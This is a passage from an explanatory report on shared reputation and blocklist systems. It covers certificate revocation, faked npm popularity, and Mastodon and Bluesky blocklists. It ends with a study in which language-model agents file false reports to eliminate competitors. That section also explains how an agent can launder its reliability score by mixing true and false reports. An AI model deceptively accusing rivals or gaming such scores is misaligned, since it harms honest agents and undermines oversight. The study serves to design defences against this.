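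The correction was fast because the error was very large and one company controlled the list. The owner of a single wrongly listed site would have had to request a review through the existing site-by-site process, which Google ran with StopBadware, a non-profit organisation.

Antivirus verdicts are harder to correct because nobody controls all of them. VirusTotal displays each company's verdict but doesn't decide it, so if 14 engines flag a program, its developer may have to persuade 14 companies to change their verdicts.

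### Faked popularity

False signals can also make a malicious tool look safe. Programmers usually get ready-made JavaScript code as packages from a registry called npm, which displays each package's download count. A high count suggests that many people have used the package without trouble. Coding agents that install packages themselves may draw the same conclusion.

*Reputation Radar #12* (2026), a bulletin from the reputation-data company Reput.io, summarises a 2026 report by the security company JFrog on an operation that exploited this assumption. JFrog spent six months tracking two dozen malicious packages that posed as mathematics and finance libraries. Their download counts totalled more than 370 million, an average of about 15 million each. Almost all the downloads came from automated accounts that kept reinstalling the packages. The operators stole about €250,000 in cryptocurrency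 before the packages came off npm.

One package from the same group also shows how separate checkers can miss the same threat. Its installation was clean, and the malicious code ran only when another program used the library. Many security scanners watch only the installation, and all of these would have cleared the package.

Download counts are unreliable even when nobody fakes them. Tenable's *Download pumping*, a report on the security company's own tests with npm packages, found that mirrors, security scanners and other automated systems add to the total. One test package changed its installation script with every new version, which the researchers expected scanners to find suspicious, and it averaged 158 downloads per version. Scanners that download a package because it looks dangerous therefore make it look more popular. This traffic could also inflate Stein's figures on tool use, which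 are based on downloads.

A pool of agent reports would avoid part of this problem by counting completed tasks instead of downloads and recording inspections separately, but it would still be vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

The reputation of a large platform can mislead in a similar way. *Reputation Radar #12* also describes attacks on nearly thirty organisations in which the malware or its installation instructions sat on genuine pages of AI services, including Claude and ChatGPT. A domain check would have correctly found a legitimate company, but this was irrelevant to whether the page the victim opened was safe. Agents would better avoid this error by sharing reports about a particular tool and version than about the domain that hosts it.

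## The record of certificate revocation

Unlike a copied antivirus verdict, a web certificate has a single issuer, which can revoke it by announcing that it is no longer valid. Many browsers never received these announcements, and some mistaken revocations stayed in force for days after the issuer had fixed them, even though having a single issuer should make mistakes easy to correct.

### What a certificate does

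A certificate links a domain name to a public key. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it uses the key to confirm that the server holds the matching private key, so an impostor can't pose as the bank. A certificate authority (CA), such as DigiCert or Let's Encrypt, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to add a random value to the domain's DNS records. The browser follows a chain of signatures from the site's certificate, usually through an intermediate certificate, to a root certificate that came with the browser or operating system.

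A certificate isn't evidence that its owner is honest, since a fraudulent shop can get one for its own domain. It may need to be revoked before it expires if a thief copies the private key or the CA discovers that it approved the wrong applicant. Most revocations have more routine causes, such as a company replacing a server.

### Ways to announce a revocation

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a file in which a CA publishes the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked. For *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015), Liu, Tome and colleagues downloaded 2,800 of these lists every day for six months. Half were smaller than 900 bytes, but the largest CAs had long lists, so the median certificate pointed to a list of 51 KB. The largest list was 76 MB, a lot to download before opening a web page. Most lists expired within a day,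 although *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) notes that an updated list can take days to appear.

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser ask the certificate authority (CA) about one certificate. The answer is "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and software can save it until it expires, typically after several days. Each query reveals to the CA which site someone is visiting. Most queries are also unencrypted, so others on the network can read them. Mozilla's *CRLite* reports that OCSP queries delayed Firefox connections by a median of 100 milliseconds.

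A website can avoid these problems by stapling, which means fetching the CA's answer and sending it with the certificate. But someone using a stolen key can leave the answer out unless the certificate is marked as requiring it. Few sites adopted stapling, and in 2025 Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates marked this way, as it announced in *Support for OCSP Must-Staple Now Disabled*.

Browser makers can also collect revocations and send them to every user in advance. Google sends Chrome users a selection called a CRLSet. Mozilla's CRLite instead covers every revoked certificate that appears in the public logs of issued certificates. It uses a compact filter that recognises all the revoked certificates but matches some valid ones by mistake. Because the logs list the certificates that exist, Mozilla can find those mistakes and add a second filter that corrects them. The complete CRLs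 are 300 MB, while CRLite downloads average 300 KB a day.

| Method | Delay | Coverage | Who learns what the user visits | If no answer or update comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | Usually up to a day, sometimes longer | All of a CA's listed revocations | Nobody learns the exact site | Most browsers tested in 2015 connected anyway |
| OCSP | Up to several days if a saved answer exists | Any certificate the CA's service covers | The CA and often others on the network | Most browsers connect anyway |
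| CRLSet | Usually one or two days to enter the set in 2014–15 | About 1% of revocations in 2025 | Nobody | Browser relies on its saved copy |
| CRLite | Updates every 12 hours | All revocations in the public logs | Nobody | Browser relies on its saved copy |

### How many revocations browsers missed

Liu and colleagues examined 5.1 million certificates from internet scans between October 2013 and March 2015. Just over 1% of unexpired certificates were revoked before Heartbleed, a software flaw disclosed in April 2014 that could expose servers' private keys. After Heartbleed, the share rose to more than 8% by the end of the scans. Even more should have been revoked, because earlier research had found that only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked their certificates did so within a month.

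Most owners who revoked a certificate also stopped using it. About 0.6% of the certificates that servers were still presenting to visitors had been revoked. Some of these were on servers belonging to Apple and the US government's trade agency, probably because administrators had replaced the certificate on some machines and missed others.

*Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites later research that found a revocation rate of 1.29% outside mass revocations. In 2025, Mozilla counted about four million revoked certificates. Let's Encrypt alone had over 387 million valid ones, according to heise online's *Schedule published*, so probably less than 1% of all certificates were revoked.

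Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system on 244 certificate set-ups to see which browsers noticed revocations. No browser handled every case correctly in its default settings. Chrome mostly checked only certificates issued after stricter identity verification, while Firefox did not check CRLs. No mobile browser in the study checked for revocations. Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users with Firefox 137 and has since extended it to Android.

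CRLSets covered few revocations in 2015. Of the 11.5 million revocations that Liu and colleagues found in CRLs, only 41,105 ever appeared in a CRLSet. Google had left most revocations out on purpose. Google engineer Adam Langley explained on his blog, ImperialViolet (2014), that most were administrative and that Google could leave them out to save space.

This works only if CAs record why they revoke certificates. Mozilla found that about half of revocations have no stated reason, and that some of those probably result from security problems the owners didn't want to reveal. Even the stated reasons are often ambiguous, so Mozilla includes every revocation.

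### Why browsers fail open

If a browser can't find out whether a certificate has been revoked, it must either connect anyway or refuse. Suppose that 1% of lookups fail for innocent reasons and 0.6% of the certificates in use are revoked. In 10,000 connections, 100 lookups fail. A browser that refused all 100 connections would block about 99 legitimate ones and, on average, less than one with a revoked certificate. Its users would find that some pages failed to load but opened normally in a rival browser.

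Browser makers therefore chose to fail open, accepting a certificate when the status lookup fails. But an attacker using a stolen key against someone visiting the real site usually has to intercept the connection, and can then block the lookup too. In ImperialViolet (2012), Langley compared a check that fails open to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash".

Kirk Hall did not accept this argument. He wanted browsers to resume checking but still connect if no reply came, and argued that users would be much safer even if only 90% of queries got an answer. Markham (2017), who worked for Mozilla, replied with the seat-belt comparison in *Certificate lifetimes*. Hall's figure is reasonable when lookups fail at random, for example when a user visits a fraudulent site that doesn't control the user's network, but not when an attacker can make every lookup fail.

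Liu and colleagues preferred failing closed, arguing that refusing connections would warn users and put pressure on CAs to run reliable services. Browser makers objected that an attacker could then make many websites unreachable by overloading a CA's servers. Liu and colleagues replied that networks of caches could handle such traffic.

An agent that can't reach a shared reputation service faces the same choice. If it fails open, an attacker who overloads the service can get a blocklisted tool accepted. If it fails closed, the same attack stops the agent from using any tool it has to look up. A local copy of the list avoids most of this problem, though the agent would need to update it regularly. The copy could be small. Entries in the CRLs averaged 38 bytes, and at that size a list of every server in the MCP registry would take up less than 1 MB.

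### GlobalSign's error in 2016

Around 7 October 2016, the CA GlobalSign revoked a certificate that linked two of its roots and listed it in a CRL. On 13 October, its OCSP service started reporting the revocation too. Some browsers then treated several of GlobalSign's intermediate certificates as revoked, and so rejected legitimate websites whose certificates depended on them.

The SSL Store's *GlobalSign Certificate Problems Accidentally Block Sites* lists Wikipedia, *The Guardian* and Dropbox among the affected sites. Dark Reading's *Thousands of secure websites dubbed insecure due to cert error* (2016) reported that thousands of sites may have been affected. Explanations of the cause differed. *GlobalSign TLS certificate revocation errors* (2016), published by Fastly, which delivers websites for its customers, attributed the errors to inaccurate OCSP responses. GlobalSign said in a statement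 quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Certificate Snafu Forces Global Sites Offline* that browsers had drawn the wrong conclusion from the responses.

GlobalSign removed the responses and cleared its own caches, but delivery networks and users' computers had already saved copies, and each response was valid for four days. Someone who received a wrong response shortly before the correction could remain locked out for almost four more days. Users could clear the saved responses, but Fastly considered this too difficult for most people.

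Fastly offered its customers new certificates signed by an unaffected intermediate. This worked immediately because the saved revocation answers didn't apply to the new certificates. Renaming a wrongly blocklisted tool would get it past the blocklist in the same way, but it would also work for a malicious tool.

The damage was limited because many browsers didn't use OCSP, and Fastly saw no notable drop in traffic. Caches can also protect users from an error. In August 2018, a faulty update at Let's Encrypt caused its main OCSP servers to return errors for 90% of the requests that reached them. Let's Encrypt's *2018.08.23 OCSP Responder Incident* (2018) reports that most answers cached before the update were unaffected. Let's Encrypt reversed the update after an hour and 46 minutes, but caches may have kept returning some of the errors for a while.

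A retraction therefore takes full effect only when the last cached copy of the wrong answer expires. An issuer can shorten the delay by making answers expire sooner, but this increases queries and reduces protection during an outage. GlobalSign knew that its wrong answers would expire in four days, but an agent that writes "this server is malicious" in its long-term notes may create a copy that never expires.

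### DigiCert's mass revocation in 2024

In July 2024, DigiCert discovered that it had skipped a required step in some of its domain control checks. In one type of check, the customer created a DNS name containing a random value from DigiCert. The name had to start with an underscore, but part of DigiCert's system neither added the underscore nor checked for it.

DigiCert (2024) told customers that the flaw affected about 0.4% of the relevant checks, and that the random value had a negligible chance of matching a real name. A commenter on the company's incident report, Rowley's *DigiCert*, disputed this account of the risk. Some services let the public create names under a shared domain but reserve those that begin with an underscore. When the underscore was missing, a user of such a service might have been able to get a certificate for someone else's domain.

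The rules of the CA/Browser Forum, an association of CAs and browser makers, require a CA to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning that it can't rely on the domain check. DigiCert identified 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. It admitted that this was probably too many, because its records didn't show which checks had included an underscore. It therefore had to revoke sound certificates along with the doubtful ones, and could have revoked fewer if it had kept better records of each check.

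#### The customers' objections

DigiCert notified customers by email on the evening of 29 July. Many, including operators of hospitals, telephone networks and cloud services, said they couldn't replace their certificates in time. Some mistook the email for a phishing attempt, and others said they never received it.

Alegeus, which runs payment systems for health benefits, went to court, arguing that it had to coordinate the change with hundreds of clients and that its contracts generally required much more than 24 hours' notice. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), Alegeus also argued that revocation would block access to healthcare accounts and that the problem was DigiCert's fault.

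On 30 July, the court temporarily prohibited DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. Within an hour, DigiCert extended the deadline for all customers to 3 August. It had also been discussing the risk to critical infrastructure with browser makers. According to Rowley's follow-up report, *DigiCert* (2024), DigiCert tried to limit the extension to exceptional cases, but so many customers claimed to be exceptional that staff couldn't review the claims in time, and nearly everyone got the extra days.

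#### The defence of the rule

*Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation*, published during the 2024 dispute, defends the 24-hour rule. It argues that an owner whose private key is stolen must replace the certificate within hours, so a company that can't do this is already at risk. A reader objected that the lawsuit itself showed Alegeus had authorised its certificates, and asked what danger there was in letting it keep them a few more days.

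The objection is persuasive for Alegeus, whose certificates were probably sound. But DigiCert couldn't examine thousands of similar claims in a day, and if the rule allowed exceptions, every customer would have a reason to ask for one. A Chrome representative suggested that some of these revocations could be avoided if CAs confirmed control of a domain by several methods, so that a flaw in one wouldn't have to invalidate the certificate.

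In *Third Parties and Certificate Revocations*, Calvano (2024) measured the effect using a survey of 16 million websites. About 1.24 million of them loaded something from a host with an affected certificate, often an advertising or font service that many sites share. About 78.5% of the 13,823 affected hosts had switched certificates by around the first deadline, so revoking on time could have disrupted about a fifth of the hosts for visitors whose browsers checked for revocation. After the final deadline, 8.2% were still using a revoked certificate.

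#### Who has to make the correction

DigiCert followed up on its mistake partly because others could punish it if it didn't. Browser makers can stop trusting a CA, and Google had announced a month earlier that Chrome would drop Entrust, whose failures included slow revocations. CAs also undergo outside audits and explain serious failures in public.

Most agent reputation systems have no equivalent of a certificate authority. A low score may come from dozens of reporters whom nobody can identify, and none of them has to investigate a complaint or withdraw a false report by a deadline. If nobody is responsible for correcting a false report, even a pool with very short cache times might never send the retraction that would clear a wrongly reported tool.

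### Expiry instead of revocation

Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only in CRLs. Aas (2025) gives privacy as the main reason in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak.

The change didn't affect people using browsers, but ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, had warned in *Intent to End OCSP Service* that it might affect other software. This matters for agents that call tools through ordinary programming libraries, because those libraries don't automatically receive the lists that Google and Mozilla send to their browsers.

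The other remedy is to issue certificates that expire sooner. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum (2025) voted to reduce the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 in three steps. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) reports that 25 of the 30 participating CAs voted in favour. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and, according to the schedule published by DigiCert, will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

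If a thief steals a key at a random point in the certificate's life and no revocation reaches the victim's browser, the key remains useful for half the certificate's lifetime on average. That was 199 days under the old limit, is 100 days now, and will be about 24 days in 2029. A four-day certificate would limit the danger about as well as an OCSP response that browsers could cache for four days. The 24-hour revocation rule therefore exempts certificates with very short lifetimes.

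Expiry also solves the problem of failing open. The browser needs only the date in the certificate and a working clock, so an attacker can't keep a certificate valid by blocking a lookup. But an honest site becomes unreachable if it fails to renew on time. Frequent renewal is practical only with automation, which most of DigiCert's affected customers lacked in 2024. Some customers with automation still couldn't replace their certificates within 24 hours. DigiCert planned to support a system that lets a CA tell the customer's software to renew early.

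Renewal helps only if someone repeats the check, since otherwise it extends the original mistake. The new rules will therefore cut the time a CA can rely on an earlier domain check from 398 days to 10. Cairn's ratings also lose weight with age, but the service has no issuer that must retest a tool before extending its approval or bad reputation.

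## Studies of community block lists

The volunteers who keep blocklists on social networks answer to almost nobody, whereas browser makers could punish DigiCert for handling a mistake badly. The volunteers' lists name people or whole communities, so researchers have been able to interview those on a list as well as those who use it.

### How volunteers share lists

Twitter (now X) let any user contact any other, so someone who received hundreds of hostile messages had to block each sender separately. Volunteers began automating this in 2012. One person or group keeps a list of accounts, and a program blocks them for every subscriber, including any accounts added later. A subscriber can therefore adopt thousands of the keeper's judgments with a few clicks.

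In *Bot-based collective blocklists in Twitter*, Geiger (2016) followed these projects for twelve months. He subscribed to several lists, read public discussions and code, and interviewed developers, but not the people they had blocked. The maintainers often revised their rules. Among other changes, they set up an appeals board, recorded the reason for each entry, required a second person to approve new entries, and split one list into several with different standards. Geiger didn't measure whether these changes reduced mistakes, but he concludes that maintaining a list helps a community work out what it regards as harassment.

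### Listing people for whom they followed

In 2014, the software engineer Randi Harper wrote the Good Game Auto Blocker in response to Gamergate, an online movement that became known for abuse of women who made or wrote about games, though its supporters said it stood for ethics in games journalism. According to Gosse and O'Meara, the program compared the followers of five of the most vocal Gamergate accounts. Jhaver, Ghoshal and colleagues (2018) report in *Online Harassment and Content Moderation* that it blocked anyone who followed more than two accounts on its short list, so people could be blocked whatever they had posted.

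The rule was quick and didn't require anyone to read abusive messages, but people follow an account for many reasons. One subscriber recalled that the list had included the fast-food company KFC, whose account followed back those who followed it. Another participant, who had been harassed, said he followed the ringleaders of such attacks to get early warnings, but a rule based on following treats him the same as their supporters. Harper's program did skip accounts on a list of known exceptions, and people could appeal.

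The rule resembles shunning, the norm in the reputation models that condemns anyone who deals with a bad partner. It was less destructive because it stopped after one step. The starting accounts were fixed, so an account wasn't added to the blocklist for following someone already on it.

The description of the list made its errors worse. When the International Game Developers Association promoted the tool, it referred to "some of the worst offenders in the recent wave of harassment". A game designer on the list told Jhaver and colleagues that he had never harassed anyone and that an association meant to protect him was accusing him. The label "follows three of these accounts" might have been true of him, but "harasser" was a much stronger claim.

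Listing by association continues on Bluesky, a newer social network. The list keeper Shadowbanner publishes an automated list of every account that follows a particular journalist and updates it daily. The blog post *lessons from a making a moderation list* describes a tool that can list everyone who liked or quoted a post. Some people quote posts to criticise them, so the tool can list a post's critics alongside its supporters.

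### Interviews with both sides

Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 14 people who subscribed to blocklists and 14 who were on the Good Game Auto Blocker list, which then contained 9,823 accounts. In each group, the researchers approached the people others mentioned most, and about one in five agreed to talk. The participants were therefore more involved in the conflict than a typical user.

Many subscribers said their experience of Twitter had improved. One had received hundreds of messages an hour for about a week, until he installed a blocker. Some noticed wrongly blocked accounts and unblocked them by hand, which they considered a minor inconvenience. All 14 people on the list thought that popular blocklists blocked people unfairly, though some didn't much mind. Two had asked for removal, and the maintainers had refused or not replied.

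An error rate can't be calculated from these interviews because the researchers didn't check what the participants had posted. They also define a false positive as an account that most subscribers would prefer not to block, so the same entry can be correct on one list and wrong on another. A malicious tool is easier to define, though agents' principals may also disagree about tools that are merely slow, intrusive or politically objectionable.

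The study also describes "blocking contagion", in which new lists copy an existing one along with its mistakes. A person on the original list then loses contact with people who have never heard of whoever keeps it. In one case the researchers found on a blog, an influential user had blocked many transgender people over minor disagreements and then shared her personal list, so everyone who subscribed to it blocked them too.

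Block Bot, the first of the Twitter lists, had more safeguards. Two moderators had to agree to add an entry, but any moderator could remove an entry alone. The moderators also saved the posts that led to each listing. According to them, people who appealed often gave up after seeing those posts, so keeping the evidence saved work as well as exposing errors. However, Block Bot didn't notify the people it listed, so those who didn't know they were listed couldn't appeal. At least once, a moderator blocked a number of people without good reason, and the others had to repair the damage.

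Participants complained about false positives on the Good Game Auto Blocker but not on Block Bot. This is weak evidence that human review works better, because the researchers recruited participants through the Good Game Auto Blocker's list and followers.

### Shared lists of Mastodon servers

Mastodon is social networking software that runs on thousands of separately managed servers, whose users can talk to each other. An administrator can't remove a troublesome user from someone else's server, but can block the whole server. *Polarization in Decentralized Online Social Networks* (2023) found more than 135,000 such blocks.

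Blocking a server affects everybody on both servers. *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web* (2021) studied servers running Pleroma, a decentralised social networking platform. It found that 95.8% of users on blocked servers had posted nothing that an automated classifier rated as harmful. However, the classifier judged posts one at a time, and an administrator may reasonably block a server because its managers refuse to deal with the other 4.2%. Blocking a shared web domain because it hosts one malicious tool raises the same difficulty, since the block also affects the harmless tools there.

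In *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 published their blocklists, and 169 of those gave reasons. Spam was the most common reason, but 40 servers cited a connection to Facebook or its owner, Meta, which is more an objection to a company than a report of abuse.

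Many administrators start from a shared block list. Zhang and colleagues compared five such lists, which combined the decisions of other servers with manual review. One of them, Seirdy's Tier-0, normally requires a server to appear on at least 15 of 27 source lists. Zhang and colleagues describe the 27 as independent, but outsiders can't confirm this because the list's keeper doesn't name them. If ten of them imported their blocks from the same place, a single decision there would supply ten of the 15 required listings, and only five more sources would have to agree.

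Voting can miss threats to small groups even when the votes are independent. CARIAD, a list from the non-profit IFTAS, is based on what large servers block. One of the 12 people Zhang and colleagues interviewed pointed out that it wasn't designed to protect Black or transgender users, because those servers' administrators mostly don't belong to the groups under attack. A pool of agents that required majority agreement could similarly fail to block a tool that harmed only a few specialised users.

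For *Fediverse Blocklists*, Gehl interviewed the people behind three shared lists, who were surprisingly critical of blocklists. IFTAS founder Jaz-Michael King called them "a terrible tool" but said that administrators had few others. All three lists have some way to appeal. The group behind The Bad Space interviews the listed server's administrator and then votes. The keeper of another list, known as Oliphant, tells administrators to make amends with the servers that blocked them. If eight of ten sources block a server and one lifts its block, the server moves to a less severe version of the list.

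IFTAS also wants to retract mistaken blocks automatically. This would work for administrators who subscribe to updates, but not for those who downloaded the list as a file.

### Measurements on Bluesky

Blocks and blocklists are public on Bluesky. *Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf et al., 2026) used this data to examine nearly the whole network in April 2025. It found 39,589 blocklists, most of which had no subscribers. The lists in use covered 8.78% of accounts, and 2.52% of users subscribed to at least one. These subscriptions produced about 16 billion blocks, compared with 119 million that users had made individually.

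The 100 most popular lists, created by 79 people, account for 66.3% of subscriptions. The most popular list had 379,036 subscribers, all of whom would automatically block any account its keeper added. Bluesky has since grown, reaching 41.41 million users at the end of 2025 (Bluesky, 2026), so the current totals are probably higher.

#### Overlap

Sokoto and colleagues found little sign that volunteers duplicated each other's work, although they had expected it. They measured overlap by dividing the number of accounts on both lists by the number on either list. The overlap was 1% or less for 99.63% of the 140 million pairs of lists. It was at least 50% for 682 pairs, and 82 pairs were identical. In 66 of the identical pairs, the lists had different creators.

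This measure can miss copying when the lists differ in size. If a list of 200,000 names includes all 1,000 names copied from another list, the overlap is only 0.005. Among the 178 lists with at least 1,000 subscribers, one pair shared 37,649 accounts. As with threat feeds, it is impossible to tell from the shared names alone whether one keeper copied the other or both noticed the same accounts independently.

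#### Mistaken listings

No reliable count of mistakes exists. Sokoto and colleagues report that 31.7% of the accounts on blocklists had never posted, including some on lists meant to stop spam. They treat this as a sign of error, and users have complained of being listed after little or no activity. But an account can be a nuisance without posting, for example by following thousands of people to attract attention, so 31.7% isn't an error rate.

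Bluesky's own removals offer a rough check on the lists' accuracy. The company had taken down 950,404 accounts, about 3% of the total. Of these, 359,595 were on a blocklist with subscribers, which is roughly one in eight of all the accounts on such lists. The lists therefore identify serious offenders much better than chance would. The other seven in eight weren't necessarily mistakes, because many lists cover things that Bluesky allows, such as AI-generated art and support for Donald Trump.

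#### Lists made for revenge

In April 2025, Bluesky (2025) acknowledged that people were using lists for harassment. It responded by hiding such lists from other users, but existing subscribers stayed subscribed.

Deleting a list may not undo its effects. Muffett, in *Reminder*, quotes a user who had been put on two "vendetta-filled" lists, one of which labelled the people on it as supporters of child sexual abuse material. Bluesky deleted both lists, but according to this user, a known bug left some of the blocks in place for former subscribers, who had no easy way to remove them. About 20 people a day were asking the user why the posts appeared as blocked. This is one person's account, and nobody has measured how many lists are made for revenge, but it shows how a retraction can fail even when a single company runs the service that distributes the list.

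### Labels instead of blocks

Bluesky also has labelling services, which attach short descriptions to posts or accounts. Users choose which services to subscribe to and what happens when a label appears, such as hiding the post.

Bluesky opened this system to volunteers in March 2024. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) reports that 62 accounts had announced themselves as labelling services by 1 May. A year later, Sokoto and colleagues found 307 active services. By then, volunteers had produced 34.5 million labels and the official services 12.3 million. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that Bluesky's own service applied 18.3 million labels in 2025, a period that overlaps with the earlier count by about three and a half months.

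An accurate label can still mislead readers. Willison describes a service that labelled people who had attended private schools. It included scholarship pupils because its creator thought they had also gained an advantage. A reader who took the label as a sign of family wealth would be wrong about those pupils.

### The dispute over proof and appeal

Defenders of blocklists argue that people under attack can't wait for proof. An attacker needs only seconds to send a message, while the target may have to deal with hundreds. King (2015), in *Better Online Living through Content Moderation*, adds that some users have post-traumatic stress disorder and need to avoid people who trigger it. Official help can also be limited. Geiger cites a three-week trial in which a non-profit group reviewed 811 reports of harassment on Twitter. The group forwarded 161 to Twitter, which acted on 89. Reviewers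 didn't forward about four out of five reports, which gives some support to caution about raw reports, though an incomplete report isn't necessarily false.

The defenders' other main argument is that nobody is owed an audience. Some of the blocklisted people whom Jhaver and colleagues interviewed agreed. Data can't be used to settle this moral question, but they can be used to measure the effects of being listed. Sokoto and colleagues found that accounts on blocklists tended to post more and gain followers in the weeks after being listed, and that blocks cut off fewer than 1% of existing follow relationships. This is evidence against the claim that blocklists generally silence people. It doesn't prove that blocking helps them, since someone in a public argument may attract both blocks and followers. Averages also hide individual losses, and a few of the listed interviewees in Jhaver and colleagues'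 study said that being listed had hurt them professionally.

Blocking a server does clearer harm. In *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024) compared users affected by such blocks with similar users who weren't. Activity fell among users of the blocked servers but not among users of the servers that blocked them. The researchers found no evidence that the blocks changed how toxic anyone's messages were. Administrators who block a server therefore have little reason to notice if the block was a mistake.

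Critics say that list keepers are unaccountable, hide their criteria and offer no real appeal. The evidence is strongest for hidden criteria. When Sokoto and colleagues sorted Bluesky's blocklists by purpose, about 60% didn't fit any category, mostly because their titles and descriptions contained too little information. Most Mastodon servers don't publish their lists. Block Bot and the main shared Mastodon lists had appeal procedures, so the complaint about appeals is too broad, but none of these studies measured how often appeals succeeded or how long they took.

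People who maintain block lists often defend them, much as email list operators do, by saying that subscribing is voluntary. But the people on a list have no say, and on Mastodon an administrator also chooses for everyone on the server. One experienced user told Zhang and colleagues that a mistaken block was "not the end of the world", because people could ask why their friends had disappeared. Agents would need another way to notice mistaken blocks. An agent that has never used a blocked currency converter won't notice that it is missing, and the agent's principal may never learn that the converter was an option.

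## Experiments on false reports by AI agents

The slanderers in Cairn's simulation were scripted to lie. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt tested whether language-model agents would file false reports without being instructed to. They made agents compete, let them report each other for breaking rules, and recorded whom each agent accused.

### Three competitions

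In the social media setting, each agent advertises a product. Every round, 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best, and each agent's reward is the number of votes it gets. In the chatbot setting, two agents answer the same request, five simulated users vote, and the winner scores a point. In the fishery, agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each agent can catch up to 100 fish a round, and the remaining fish breed. If the stock falls below 100, the fishery collapses and the agents earn nothing more.

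Ye and Steinhardt adapted the rules of conduct from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. An agent could report another by naming it and giving a reason, and the instructions described reporting violations as every agent's responsibility. At first, a single report removed the reported agent, which earned nothing for the rest of the run. Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, with 16 to 64 agents in the social media and chatbot settings and 4 to 20 in the fishery.

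Half the agents were good and half were bad. The researchers made bad agents in two ways. One was finetuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples. They finetuned a Qwen3 model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, all unrelated to the competitions or to reporting. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. The good agents got the same amount of training on good advice and secure code.

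The other way was to give a model hostile instructions. One version told it to win at all costs, a second added a hint that the enforcement system could eliminate competitors, and a third explicitly told it to use reports to eliminate them.

A separate model, GPT-5 mini, read each agent's recent output and decided whether the agent had broken a rule. A report counted as false if GPT-5 mini had not flagged the reported agent.

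### Reports against rivals

The finetuned bad agents broke more rules than the good ones. In the social media and chatbot settings, a much larger share of their reports was false, although nobody had told them to attack competitors. Some wrote down their motive, including one that reported the seller of a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Only bad agents reasoned openly like this. Since one report was enough to remove an agent, those that had broken no rules disappeared nearly as fast as violators in both settings.

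In the fishery, the finetuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, and violators disappeared faster than other agents. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives. An advertiser gains when any popular rival is removed, honest or not. A fisher loses most from neighbours who overfish, so even a selfish fisher has a reason to report real offenders.

Fishers could also see everyone's catch, which may have made accurate accusations easier. But agents told to win at all costs saw the same catches and still filed so many false reports that most of the fishers were gone within three rounds. In the other two settings, that instruction raised false reporting only modestly. Prompted agents there approached the finetuned agents' level of false reporting only when they also got a hint about abusing the system.

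The main findings held when the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, GPT-OSS-120B. Raising the number of bad training examples from 10,000 to 20,000 increased false reports, but adding competitors had no clear effect.

The judge also made mistakes. When a stronger model reviewed the transcripts, its verdicts matched the judge's for 81–89% of agents. Of the agents that the judge had cleared, the stronger model found violations in 13% in the social media setting and 28% in the chatbot setting. Some reports counted as false were therefore probably true. These errors would affect good and bad reporters alike, so they are unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups.

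### Five rules for handling a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five rules, which differ in what a report does and what happens to a reporter who is wrong.

| Rule | Effect of a report | Effect on the reporter if a check rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove on report | Removes the target at once | No check takes place |
| Check first | Triggers a check, which can remove the target | None |
| Remove the false reporter | Triggers a check, which can remove the target | Removes the reporter |
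| Weight by reliability | Counts towards triggering a check | Later reports count for less |
| Escalating penalties | Counts towards triggering a check | Each further error costs more than the last |

The checker is a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, because a large one would be expensive to run on every report. It reads the rules, the target's visible actions over the last three rounds, and the reporter's reason. The platform removes the target only if the checker finds a clear violation.

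The reliability rule adapts the beta rule. If the checker has upheld *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, the agent's reliability is

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+f}$$

A newcomer starts with a reliability of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to the target's suspicion score, and the platform runs a check when that score reaches 2/3, so one newcomer can trigger a check alone. If a newcomer's first report fails, its reliability drops to 1/2, and its next report is no longer enough by itself.

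The escalating rule counts the first rejected report three times, the second six times, the third nine times, and so on:

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+3(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

Under both formulas, reliability only affects whether a check takes place. A trusted agent that lies still succeeds only if the checker makes a mistake, but every check it triggers is another chance for one.

### Reputation laundering

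A reporter can defeat the simple reliability rule by filing two true reports for every false one. After *n* false reports, its reliability is (2+2*n*)/(3+3*n*), which is always 2/3, so it can keep accusing honest agents forever and still have as much influence as a newcomer. If it files one true report for every two false ones, its reliability falls towards 1/3 but never reaches it, so two such reporters can always trigger a check together.

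Counting every rejected report three times raises the number of true reports needed to offset a false one, but it doesn't stop laundering. The table shows what happens to a reporter that keeps filing two true reports for each false one.

| True reports | False reports | Simple rule | Fixed triple penalty | Escalating penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
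| 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

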